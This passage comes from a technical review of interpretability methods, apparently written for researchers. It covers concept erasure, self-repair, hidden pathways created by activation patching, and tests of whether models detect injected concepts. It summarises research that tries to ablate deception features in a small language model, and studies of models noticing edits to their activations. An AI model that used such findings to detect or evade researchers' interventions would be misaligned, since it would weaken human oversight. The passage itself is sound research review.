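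A goal learned in training is not written down, so the researcher has to infer what it refers to from the training itself, which may not give a single answer. In the maze network's training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, so rewards for reaching the cheese also rewarded going to the corner. The cheese is the intended referent only because the designers meant it to be. Researchers still need the training record to find proxies, since someone who did not know where the cheese had been would have little reason to test the corner.

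A trained goal may also have no representation that an activation edit could change. *Searching for Goals* describes an agent of about 5 million parameters that learned to play Craftax, a survival game about gathering resources and making tools. Linear probes could predict the agent's likely next goals, but probes on the raw game state did just as well, so the activations seemed to add nothing. Steering along the probes' directions did not make the agent pursue different goals, but changing its weights did. The researchers trained copies of the agent further on single goals, such as killing cows. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the weights that had changed most into the original agent was enough to make it as good at the new goal as the copy.

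The researchers suspect that the transplanted weights strengthened immediate responses, such as approaching a cow on sight, without giving the agent a goal in any deeper sense. Such an agent could be unaffected by every activation edit in the test and still be easy to redirect. So for a trained goal, an edit that changes nothing is weak evidence that behaviour follows the referent. Experimenters should at least repeat the test with edits to the weights and compare the agent with copies trained on a different goal.

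In the robot experiments, the goal came from the instruction, but training had tied the names of objects to particular places. Zhang and colleagues separated these influences in $\pi_{0.5}$ by blocking one route from the instruction at a time. With neither route blocked, the arm reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. This fell to 0 when they stopped the image tokens from reading the instruction, which is how the model connects a name to what the camera shows. It rose to 64 when they instead stopped the movement-generating tokens from reading the instruction directly. In familiar scenes, the arm reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes even with this direct route blocked, so the conflict did not show up in ordinary tests.

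A language model will have learned similar associations about insulin, including that people keep it in fridges. An experimenter could measure their influence by inventing a drug name, defining it in the prompt and running the same cases with it. The model has no trained associations with the new name, so any difference between the two versions would show how much of its behaviour comes from the word "insulin" rather than the instruction.

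## What survives an edit: leftover information and self-repair

Suppose a researcher erases the concept of insulin from the clinic agent's activations, and the agent still puts the insulin pen in the cool box. Perhaps its goal is about the pen itself and doesn't depend on the concept. But the edit may also have left the concept in place, later layers may have rebuilt it, or other parts of the model may have compensated for the loss. In those cases the agent never had to act without the concept, so its success is weak evidence about what the goal refers to.

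### What nonlinear probes recover

LEACE gives every class the same average activation, which prevents only linear probes from detecting the class. A study by He and colleagues measured what information remains in four image models' numerical summaries of face photographs. They erased one attribute at a time and scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random face with the attribute above a random face without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE and 0.538–0.554 on new photographs. Small neural networks scored 0.863–0.903.

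Language models may store concepts more linearly than this. Still, the layers after an edit are nonlinear, so they could in principle use information that a linear probe misses. They may not do so in practice, because they are frozen and learned to read the concept in its original form, while a new probe can learn the leftover form from labelled examples.

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues conjectured that blocking every nonlinear probe requires either destroying other information or knowing in detail how the data was generated. They suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it. In the worst case, the activations could hold the concept in encrypted form, where no feasible computation could find it.

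Early attempts at nonlinear erasure mapped activations into a richer space of features and erased the concept linearly there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain why this falls short. It protects against linear probes in the new space, but a probe that is nonlinear in that space can still succeed. Their own method trains an encoder to reduce a measure of dependence between activations and labels:

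$$\frac{1}{n^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH).$$

$K$ holds the similarity between every pair of activations, $L$ does the same for the labels, and $H$ subtracts averages. The measure is large when inputs with similar activations tend to share a label. For suitable similarity functions, its true value is zero only if activations and labels are independent, in which case no probe of any kind can predict the label better than guessing. But researchers can only estimate the true value from a sample.

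Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use the same measure in an autoencoder, a network that compresses an activation $x$ into a code $z$ and then reconstructs it. Their decoder receives the concept's label $c$ along with the code, so the code has no need to contain the label. Training minimises

$$\|x-d(z,c)\|^2+\lambda_{\text{ind}}\,\text{dependence}(z,c).$$

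They tested it on BERT's representations of short biographies. When erasure had reduced the accuracy of gender probes to about 56%, which they treat as roughly chance, a classifier could still identify the person's profession 74% of the time. With Akbari and colleagues' method, profession accuracy was 56%, or 61% when the method could use profession labels during erasure. With LEACE, it had been 77.3% on the same kind of data, so protecting against nonlinear probes still seems to lower profession accuracy somewhat, although the two experiments may not be strictly comparable.

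The result doesn't refute the conjecture. Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction and perfect independence together would give full protection, but they don't prove that training achieves either. Their proof also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation. That assumption fails for a concept like caloric, which people inferred from heat.

To use the method inside a running model, the researcher has to turn the code back into an activation that later layers can use. When Simai and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B away from toxic text, they found that replacing the whole activation at every step could cause reconstruction errors to build up. They instead added the decoder's predicted change to the original activation, which lowered a toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.074 at the standard strength. This steers the model but doesn't guarantee erasure,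 because the original activation remains, along with any trace of the concept that the decoder failed to model.

### Leakage within subgroups

An edit can make a concept undetectable across a whole dataset, but even a linear probe may still detect it within parts of that dataset. Suppose half of a set of drug mentions come from texts about diabetes, and insulin makes up 80% of the mentions in those texts and 20% elsewhere. After an edit, the average activation along some direction might be as follows.

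| | Texts about diabetes | Other texts | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Other drugs | −1.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

The overall averages match, so the edit has achieved linear guardedness. But within each kind of text, insulin is 0.6 higher than other drugs, so a model that can infer the kind of text from the rest of the prompt can still distinguish insulin from the other drugs.

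This pattern appears in the 19,237 chest X-rays that He and colleagues used. A collapsed lung appeared in about 88% of the images with a chest tube and 11% of the rest. After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data. On new images, the best attack scored 0.804, below the 0.886 possible from the diagnosis alone. But among images with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still detect the tube with a score of 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure. Neither of the first two checks had shown that the image summaries still held information about the tube beyond the diagnosis.

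Some of that came from nonlinear recovery, and some came from LEACE's guarantee covering only the data used to fit it. To isolate the effect of subgroups, He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the data the attacker would see. A linear attacker who knew the diagnosis still scored 0.564 in one diagnosis group and 0.530 in the other. With their within-diagnosis variant of LEACE, these scores fell to 0.502 and 0.483.

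On the face photographs, within-subgroup scores after LEACE were 0.860–0.900, and 91.5–97.3% of the original leakage survived. Most of this seems to be nonlinear recovery again, because attackers that didn't use the subgroups did about as well. For one of the models, a linear attacker given the subgroup scored 0.579 on average and 0.619 for the attributes most strongly associated with it. Leakage that depends on subgroups alone was therefore modest, and it increased with the strength of the association.

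Even after a complete erasure, a concept can still be recoverable within subgroups of the data. He and colleagues give the example of an activation that holds a single bit, which is 1 when the concept and the context differ and 0 when they agree. If the concept and the context are independent coin flips, the bit is independent of the concept, and no probe on it can do better than chance. But anyone who also knows the context can work out the concept exactly, and a language model has the context at other token positions. He and colleagues did not test whether language models use such leftovers, but the possibility is a reason to probe within topics, prompt templates and speakers as well as across the whole dataset.

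### Concepts that later layers rebuild

If a researcher erases the concept of insulin from the tokens that describe the pen, an attention head in a later layer can restore it using the phrase "injects before meals" in the patient's notes. A probe for insulin would then fail just after the edit but succeed a few layers later.

The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Some of Gurnee and colleagues' swaps worked only because later layers re-expressed them in lens coordinates. Rushing and Nanda (2024) suggest a more general mechanism in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. An early component writes a signal that some task needs doing, and the first head able to do it does so and probably also writes a signal that the task is complete. If a researcher removes that head, the first signal remains and a later head responds to it.

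One test used heads that copy a name to the output. Certain later heads began copying names too when given the residual stream that the usual name-copying heads read. Some simpler heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have such substitutes, so this kind of self-repair probably doesn't occur in every task.

Whether rebuilding an erased concept spoils an experiment depends on what the researcher wants to imitate. A chemist who has given up caloric should not infer its presence again from a hot stove, so a model that rebuilds an eliminated concept has not eliminated it. In the clinic example, a successful agent should use the notes to find the pen. But if the notes fully restore the old concept of insulin, the agent has used that concept to identify the pen, and the test gives no evidence about a revised one.

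### Self-repair

Behaviour can also survive an edit because other components compensate, without any of them recovering the concept. Researchers first noticed this in 2022 while studying how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Certain attention heads copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers removed those heads, others that had done little before began to copy the name. The researchers called these backup heads and suspected that they came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

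McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often then pushed harder towards the right answer, which they called the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLP layers (the parts of a transformer that process each position separately) normally push against the leading answer, and they also pushed less after the replacement. In the middle layers, the two effects together made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit.

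Their small model distinguishes cancellation from self-repair. One component contributes $x$, a later component contributes $f$, and the output is $y=x+f$. If $f=-x$, the later component cancels the earlier one, and $y$ is 0 with or without the ablation. If $f$ is normally 0 but supplies the usual value of $x$ whenever $x$ is missing, $y$ keeps that usual value. The ablation leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases, but the later component starts doing something new only in the second.

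Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct contribution. For example, if a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair across several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

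They identified two causes of self-repair. One is normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. Removing a head usually reduces the stream's norm, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains. This made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. The other is a small set of anti-erasure neurons, which partly cancel a head's contribution. If a head contributes $x$ and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, removing the head removes the subtraction too, and the logit falls by only $0.3x$. The neurons involved changed with the prompt. For one head in a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

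### Counterweights that were already active

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much apparent self-repair is cancellation. In their account, the later unit was already opposing the earlier one, and deleting the earlier unit removes what the later one was responding to.

A deletion can't show this, because it tests only one changed value. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the size of the change. They asked four models whether statements were true, and paired each statement with a false or true twin. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. They set the core's activation to

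$$a(\lambda)=m-\frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta ,$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between its values on the two statements and $\Delta$ is the twin's value minus the original. A dose of $\lambda=1$ leaves the core unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the core its value on the twin.

At each dose, they then replaced a later unit's activation with its value on the twin and measured how much support the verdict lost. This gave the unit's contribution $E$, which is negative if the unit opposes the verdict. They fitted a line to it:

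$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda .$$

Most contributions changed gradually, whereas the contribution of a unit that switched on only after damage should stay flat and then jump. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B has an intercept of −0.20 and a slope of −0.65. By the fitted line, it contributes −0.85 in the unedited model, −0.20 at a dose of 0 and +0.46 at −1. Removing the core's signal removes most of this neuron's opposition, which hides part of the damage.

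The team then tested doses of ½ and −½, which they had not used to fit the lines. The lines' predictions were typically off by about 9% of the range of a unit's responses. A curve through the same three points predicted the responses at the new doses better, so the results support a gradual response but not specifically a linear one. A gradual response is enough to argue against a sudden switch.

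Their term for these units, "counterweights", fits some better than others. A unit with a negative slope contributes less as the core's signal grows, but it doesn't necessarily oppose the verdict in the unedited model. One neuron in Mistral 7B has an intercept of 0.25 and a slope of −0.05, so it supports the verdict throughout, and slightly more when the core is damaged.

Ahmad and colleagues also returned to the name-copying task in GPT-2 Small. Seven of the ten later heads that their edit could reach followed the rule, all with negative slopes, and five of the seven were among the original backup heads. The steepest slope by far, −0.89, was for a head that other researchers had already found to suppress whatever the model was about to predict.

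This is good evidence that a standing relation between units explains much of the apparent repair, at least for these tasks, but it doesn't yet explain all of it. The main experiments covered one task at one token, and the team chose units whose weights favoured or suppressed words about truth. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation, far less than Rushing and Nanda found, but the team swapped the core's values instead of deleting a head, and a swap need not shorten the residual stream.

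These studies also differ from concept erasure because they remove heads, layers or neurons, whereas LEACE removes directions that many components may write to. McGrath and colleagues left open whether the Hydra effect occurs for features. If it does, a clinic agent could keep cooling the pen after losing a concept that normally affects its choice, because a unit that had been counteracting the concept's effect stopped doing so.

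### Ablation followed by training

Further training can also restore an erased concept. In *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko (2025) tried to remove deception from DistilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters. With a dataset of 1,000 true and 1,000 deceptive statements, Kapelko used sparse autoencoders at two layers to find features that responded much more strongly to the deceptive ones. Each cycle removed up to 50 such features and then trained the model for five passes on the deceptive statements alone.

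The deception score fell after each ablation but recovered during training, often to above its starting level, and showed no lasting decline over ten cycles. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from about 41.5 to 56.5, so the model's general predictions got worse.

Kapelko takes this as evidence that the model spreads deception across many components that it also uses for other things, but the experiment is too weak to establish that. Training a model on deceptive statements should bring back features for deceptive statements, whether or not the original concept was easy to remove. Perplexity rose mainly during this training, so the rise may reflect forgetting caused by training on a narrow range of text. Kapelko acknowledges that a control removing random features would have made the evidence stronger. The score also measured how features responded, not whether the model deceived anyone.

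When Kapelko kept blocking the features found in the first cycle, perplexity rose to as much as 120 after one round of training, because the model's representations had changed and the old feature list no longer described them. An experimenter who lets an edited agent keep learning therefore has to search for the concept again before concluding that it is still absent.

### Checks after an edit

The first check for leftover information is to train new probes on the edited model, at every later layer and every token position where the concept could matter. These should include nonlinear probes, and the researcher should score them on new data and within subgroups. Probes trained before the edit are not enough, because an edit can move a concept to a direction they don't detect.

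If later layers rebuild the concept, the researcher can erase it at each layer in turn, as concept scrubbing does, and apply the edit to the other positions that supply it. The researcher can also clamp the concept's later coordinates at a neutral value. If behaviour changes only with the clamp, the rebuilt concept was probably supporting the original behaviour. Clamping unrelated coordinates as a control tests whether clamping itself causes the change.

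To control for compensation, the researcher records the outputs of the suspected compensating units in an unedited run and holds them at those values in the edited run. Units that normally counteract the concept's effect then continue to do so, instead of weakening and hiding the loss caused by the edit. The researcher freezes only the suspected units because freezing every later component would also block the ordinary route by which a concept affects behaviour.

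| Finding when behaviour has not changed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| New probes still read the concept just after the edit | The edit left information behind |
| Probes fail just after the edit but succeed at later layers | Later layers rebuilt the concept |
| Probes fail throughout, but behaviour changes when suspected compensators stay at their unedited values | Other components made up for the loss |
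| Probes fail throughout, and neither kind of clamp changes behaviour | Behaviour probably does not depend on the concept |

The researcher should also vary the strength of the edit, because "removing" a concept can mean very different things. Suppose a neuron takes the value 12 on true statements and 10 on false ones. Setting it to 0 is a strong edit, a dose of −11 for the true statements and +11 for the false ones on Ahmad and colleagues' scale. Setting it to 11, the midpoint, would remove the difference. Replacing an activation with its average over the data is usually closer to neutral, but for one of the two core heads in GPT-2 Small, it gave 40% of the prompt pairs a dose outside the range from −1 to 1.

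Researchers can use the same scale for a concept direction. In the clinic, the researcher would move the items' insulin coordinate in steps from its normal value, through the midpoint between insulin and saline, to the value for saline. Moving it further risks triggering hidden pathways that ordinary inputs never use. If the agent's choice shifts gradually towards another item, the concept was affecting the choice, even if deletion alone seemed harmless. If the agent cools the pen at every step and the probes detect no trace of the old concept, it is probably finding the pen in some other way.

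## Internal states that never occur naturally

The later layers of a model were trained on the activations that ordinary text produces. An edit can create an activation outside that range, which the later layers were not trained to handle. If the model's answer then changes, the cause may be a hidden pathway, a computation that ordinary inputs never trigger. In that case, the new answer is poor evidence about how the model normally uses the concept.

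### Patching one of two correlated features

Suppose a model represents each item in the clinic's storeroom with two numbers. One, $x$, is high if the item is insulin, and the other, $y$, is high if it has to stay cold. In ordinary texts the two go together, so insulin sits near $(1,1)$ and saline near $(-1,-1)$. A later layer computes the score

$$s = y + 3\max(0,\;x-y-1),$$

and the agent puts the item in the cool box if $s$ is positive. For ordinary items, $x$ and $y$ are nearly equal, so the second term is 0 and the model decides by $y$ alone.

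Now a researcher copies one of the two numbers from a text about insulin into a text about saline.

| Activation | $x$ | $y$ | Score | What produces the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin, no edit | 1 | 1 | 1 | The ordinary term |
| Saline, no edit | −1 | −1 | −1 | The ordinary term |
| Saline with insulin's $x$ | 1 | −1 | 2 | The term that is normally 0 |
| Saline with insulin's $y$ | −1 | 1 | 1 | The ordinary term |

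Both patches make the agent cool the saline. Copying $y$ works through the route the model actually uses, but copying $x$ works only through the term that contributes nothing for ordinary items, so someone who saw the result could wrongly conclude that the model decides by $x$. The two patched activations are equally far from the nearest ordinary item, so a researcher cannot use distance to tell which patch is misleading.

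*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that internal states that never occur naturally are hard to avoid when an edit changes only some coordinates. If natural activations fill a circle of radius $r$, combining one coordinate from a point on its edge with the other coordinate from another edge point can give a result $r\sqrt2$ from the centre. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes contains every such combination. Correlated features fill a slanted region, so some combinations fall outside it.

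The team also measured the effect in language models. They compared edited with natural activations using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. Adding the difference between two average activations, patching a learned subspace and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction all pushed activations further from the natural set than the natural baseline. The autoencoder did this even though its reconstruction is supposed to leave the activation unchanged.

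### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call the gap between edited and natural activations divergence, and they do not treat all of it as a problem. Divergence is harmless when the later computation ignores it. Let $\psi$ stand for everything the model computes after the edit. The directions that make no difference to it are

$$\{\,v : \psi(h+v)=\psi(h)\ \text{for every natural activation } h\,\}.$$

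A later layer may use only the sign of a feature. An edit can then combine values that never occur together without affecting the result, as long as that feature's sign stays the same.

Divergence is pernicious when it triggers a hidden pathway that changes the output. In the team's example, a small circuit with three units sorts inputs into classes A and B. Adding the difference between the class averages to two B inputs made the circuit classify both as A. For one input, the three units took exactly the same values as they do for an ordinary A input. For the other, the only active unit was one that had been inactive on every natural input. The same edit can therefore work properly on one input and through a hidden pathway on another, so a researcher has to check more than one input.

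Pernicious divergence can also go undetected in testing. When Grant and colleagues added a context signal to the circuit, the circuit still classified the edited input as A while the signal was below 0.75. Above 0.75 it classified the input as a third class, C, although on ordinary inputs the signal never had this effect below 1. They call this a dormant behavioural change. Similarly, a clinic agent with an edited concept of insulin could behave sensibly in every storeroom the researcher tried and fail in another.

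Whether a divergence is harmful depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Someone who only wants to control the output may not mind a hidden pathway. But a researcher who swaps coordinates to make the agent treat insulin as saline is making a stronger claim, that the later layers now handle the insulin pen as they handle ordinary saline. A hidden pathway would make that claim false.

### The dispute over subspace patching

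In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how to build a misleading patch on purpose. The patch combines a direction that differs between the two inputs but affects nothing downstream with a direction that would affect the output but normally does not vary.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x,0,x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output doesn't depend on the first value, and the second is 0 for every input. Suppose we patch the network's run on input 1 along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, using the value from input 5. The hidden values become $(3,2,1)$ and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$. Copying the third value, which normally carries the signal, would give the same output. The patch works because the first value differs between the two inputs and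 the second affects the output.

Transformers have many dimensions in which such states can arise. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them into the 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the layer's activation have no effect on later computation.

Makelov and colleagues tested the idea on the sentences in which GPT-2 Small has to work out whether Mary or John received something. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by trying out patches, to find a direction for the order of the two names. They searched both an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task and the residual stream. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. At 100% the model favors neither name on average, and above 100% it favors the wrong one.

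| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The three patches had similar effects in the residual stream. In the MLP layer, most of the effect came from a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself, and copying the layer's whole natural activation had a small opposite effect. The team scored the patches on new names and sentence templates, so overfitting does not explain the result. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

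They also applied the argument to ROME, a method for editing facts in a model's weights. A ROME edit is close to a patch along one direction, and its effect nearly vanished when the team removed the disconnected part of that patch. This may explain why ROME can change a fact by editing layers that don't store it. Similarly, an edit that redefines "publisher" in the weights may add a new route to the new definition and leave the old concept in place.

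Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, agree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this geometry will be common. They deny that it is an illusion, since it arises because natural activations need not line up with the directions that later layers read. They also point out that testing a direction by removing its disconnected part rejects good directions too. In the copying network, the output depends on the direction $(0,2,1)$, so even the third hidden value lies partly in a direction that the output ignores. With that part removed, patching the third value from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

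Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. The direction in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, on a task that GPT-2 gets right 91.6% of the time, and they read that as a failure to find anything. In a separate experiment on factual recall, each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, which they say trains it only to return the other answer.

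The objection to the removal test is sound, but the comparison with the whole activation still suggests that this layer was not carrying the position of the names. Wu and colleagues found much the same, with DAS redirecting 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. The remaining dispute is largely about how to score a patch. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components contribute to the preference, so a patch that removes half of it matters even if it rarely flips an answer. A researcher who counted flipped answers would have rejected the direction, while one who used logit differences, the usual measure, could have taken it for the model's own concept.

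### Planting hidden pathways

Neither side could count how often misleading patches occur, because nobody knows which successful edits to a real model worked for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by planting hidden pathways themselves. Each planted unit computes

$$a=\max(0,\;u\cdot x-b),$$

where $x$ is the input to a later MLP layer, $u$ is a chosen direction, and $b$ lies just above the highest value of $u\cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore 0 on all of those prompts and leaves the model's behaviour on them unchanged, but an edit that pushes $u\cdot x$ past $b$ switches it on.

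Liu and Chen planted 24 such units at a time in GPT-2 Small, Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The units acted through new neurons, through one existing neuron, or through 64 existing neurons. In the hardest version, the units acted through 128 neurons whose values Liu and Chen clipped to their natural ranges, so that only the combination of values was unusual. The models had to choose "he" or "she" after openings such as "The king from Paris said that", or a verb that agreed with its subject. Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million edits across 928 configurations, then switched the planted units off to see which successful edits stopped working.

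This let the researchers score methods meant to detect wrong-mechanism successes by AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. Two common measures of distance from natural activations scored 0.21–0.46 on the gender task, below chance for every model, and neither exceeded 0.62 on either task. Successes through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking edit can change the decision through a hidden pathway, while a genuine success often takes a larger change.

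This is a problem for tools that sort edits by distance. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library for studying reward models, the models that score answers during training. The library labels a patch pernicious if it lands far from natural activations and has a large effect. Both patches in the storeroom example would get the same label, since they land equally far away and both change the decision. The library uses Mahalanobis distance, which scored from 0.28 to 0.82 in Liu and Chen's benchmark, depending on the model, task and type of pathway.

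Their own method, hidden-pathway contribution (HPC), looks downstream of the edit. It reruns the edited model while holding each later MLP neuron within the range it takes in natural runs that give the same answer. If $D$ is the difference between the two answers' logits after the edit, and $D_{\text{clamped}}$ is the same difference with the neurons held in range, then

$$\text{HPC}=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \operatorname{sign}(D)\,(D-D_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median of } |D| \text{ on natural prompts}} .$$

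A value of 0 means that the decision did not depend on unusual activity, and a value of 1 means that clamping removed a preference as large as the model typically has on natural prompts. HPC scored 0.82–1.00 for pathways that pushed single neurons out of range, which mainly confirms that it works as designed, since it was built to find such pathways. When every neuron stayed in range, HPC scored only 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models. A variant that first moves each later layer's activity towards nearby natural activity scored 0.73–0.85 on the Pythia models and on verb agreement in Qwen, but 0.48 on gender in Qwen. Detecting pathways that keep every neuron in range is still an open problem.

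For the benchmark, Liu and Chen also trained DAS, which learns directions, on models that already contained planted pathways it could use as shortcuts. The table shows the share of DAS's successes in which the pathways supplied more than half of the margin, for the three types that push single neurons out of range.

| Model | Gender of the pronoun | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
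| Pythia 1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

On the gender task, 81–100% of the successes relied mainly on the planted units. The training searches for any direction that produces the right answer, and the planted units often made this easier than the model's own computation did.

Planted pathways show what could go wrong but not how often it does, so Liu and Chen also ran HPC on the unmodified models. They counted a success as suspicious if its HPC was above 1. Among ordinary edits, including whole-activation patches, added average differences and DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model and task. They then barred DAS from the directions that carried most of the signal, to see whether it would work through other directions. In Pythia 6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes with this restriction was suspicious. The exception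 was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on verb agreement were suspicious (49 of 154 in one set of runs and 47 of 155 in another).

The Qwen cases are only candidates, because nobody knows the model's real mechanism there. Self-repair could also distort the measure if later components respond to the clamping. The reassuring results are uncertain too. On planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes that pushed single neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that kept every neuron in range. Hidden pathways that keep every neuron in range could therefore be common in unmodified models without showing up in these figures.

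### Models that report an injected concept

A model may also respond to the edit itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations. He then added the vector for a word such as "dust" or "poetry" and asked whether the model detected anything. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. He counted only answers that reported the injection before mentioning the word, so the model could not have inferred the injection from its own output. The released models never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injection also did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

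The model usually did not report weak injections, and strong ones made it talk about the concept, lose track of the question or write garbled text. In one failure, Lindsey injected "ocean" and Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, adding, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

Other researchers have found that open models can also detect when a concept has been injected. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At its best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of usable answers, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". They conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify what it is.

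Qwen's reports of injected thoughts partly reflect a bias towards saying yes. At many layers, it was just as likely to report that another model had received an injection. Even at a layer and strength where it reported its own injections clearly more often than another model's, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. Its reports of its own injected thoughts were still more frequent, so the bias doesn't explain everything.

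The ability to detect injected vectors seems to come from training after pretraining. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that the pretrained version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. The paper traced detection in the finished model to early features that respond to the added vector and suppress later features that favour answering "No". Ablating the direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false reports from 0% to 7.3%. So an edit made for another purpose can change how readily a model reports an injection.

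A model's reports can also understate what its activations contain. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed the first turn of a conversation, then removed the injection before asking the model about it. The injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. With or without the document, a signal that something had been injected appeared in the later middle layers and weakened before the output.

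In the clinic, some outcomes could therefore be reactions to the edit and not to the new concept. An agent that stops and reports a malfunction would count as breaking down, even though it might still understand the goal. This is probably rare when nobody has mentioned tampering. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injection. But the possibility of detection is another reason not to use a random direction as the only control. Opus 4.1 reported random vectors only when they were much longer than concept vectors, and then in only 9 of 100 trials. A swap between two unrelated items would be a closer control, because it should be about as noticeable as the swap under study.

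Detecting an edit does not make a model resist it. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report injections, and the best model reported them for 95.5% of new concepts. They also tested five of the models with vectors that steered towards wrong answers to factual questions. The trained versions gave the targeted answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals, partly because they stayed fluent in cases where the originals did not. All of these studies added a vector to the activations, so their detection rates may not carry over to erasures or swaps.

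### Keeping edited states natural

One remedy is resampling, or patching the whole activation instead of part of it. Each copied activation is then natural on its own, though the activations around it may come from a text that contradicts it. In Liu and Chen's unmodified models, no successful whole-activation patch was suspicious. Whole-activation patching is less precise, however, because it copies everything that differs between the two texts.

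Projection keeps the narrower edit and then moves the result to the nearest natural activation. In the storeroom example, ordinary items lie along a diagonal line, and the point on that line nearest to either patched activation is $(0,0)$, where the score is 0, so projection would undo both the genuine success and the false one. In Grant and colleagues' circuit, projection also removed the false success, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused the effect. But the projected point is the average of the two natural A inputs, and the circuit doesn't classify that average as A either, so a point between natural activations is not always one that the model processes like a natural one.

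Grant and colleagues' own proposal builds the constraint into the search for a direction. For each edit, they average natural activations from inputs that already have the features the edit is meant to produce. Call this average $h_{\text{CL}}$, for counterfactual latent, and the edited activation $\hat h$. The added training loss is

$$L_{\text{CL}}=\tfrac12\lVert\hat h-h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2-\tfrac12\cos(\hat h,h_{\text{CL}}),$$

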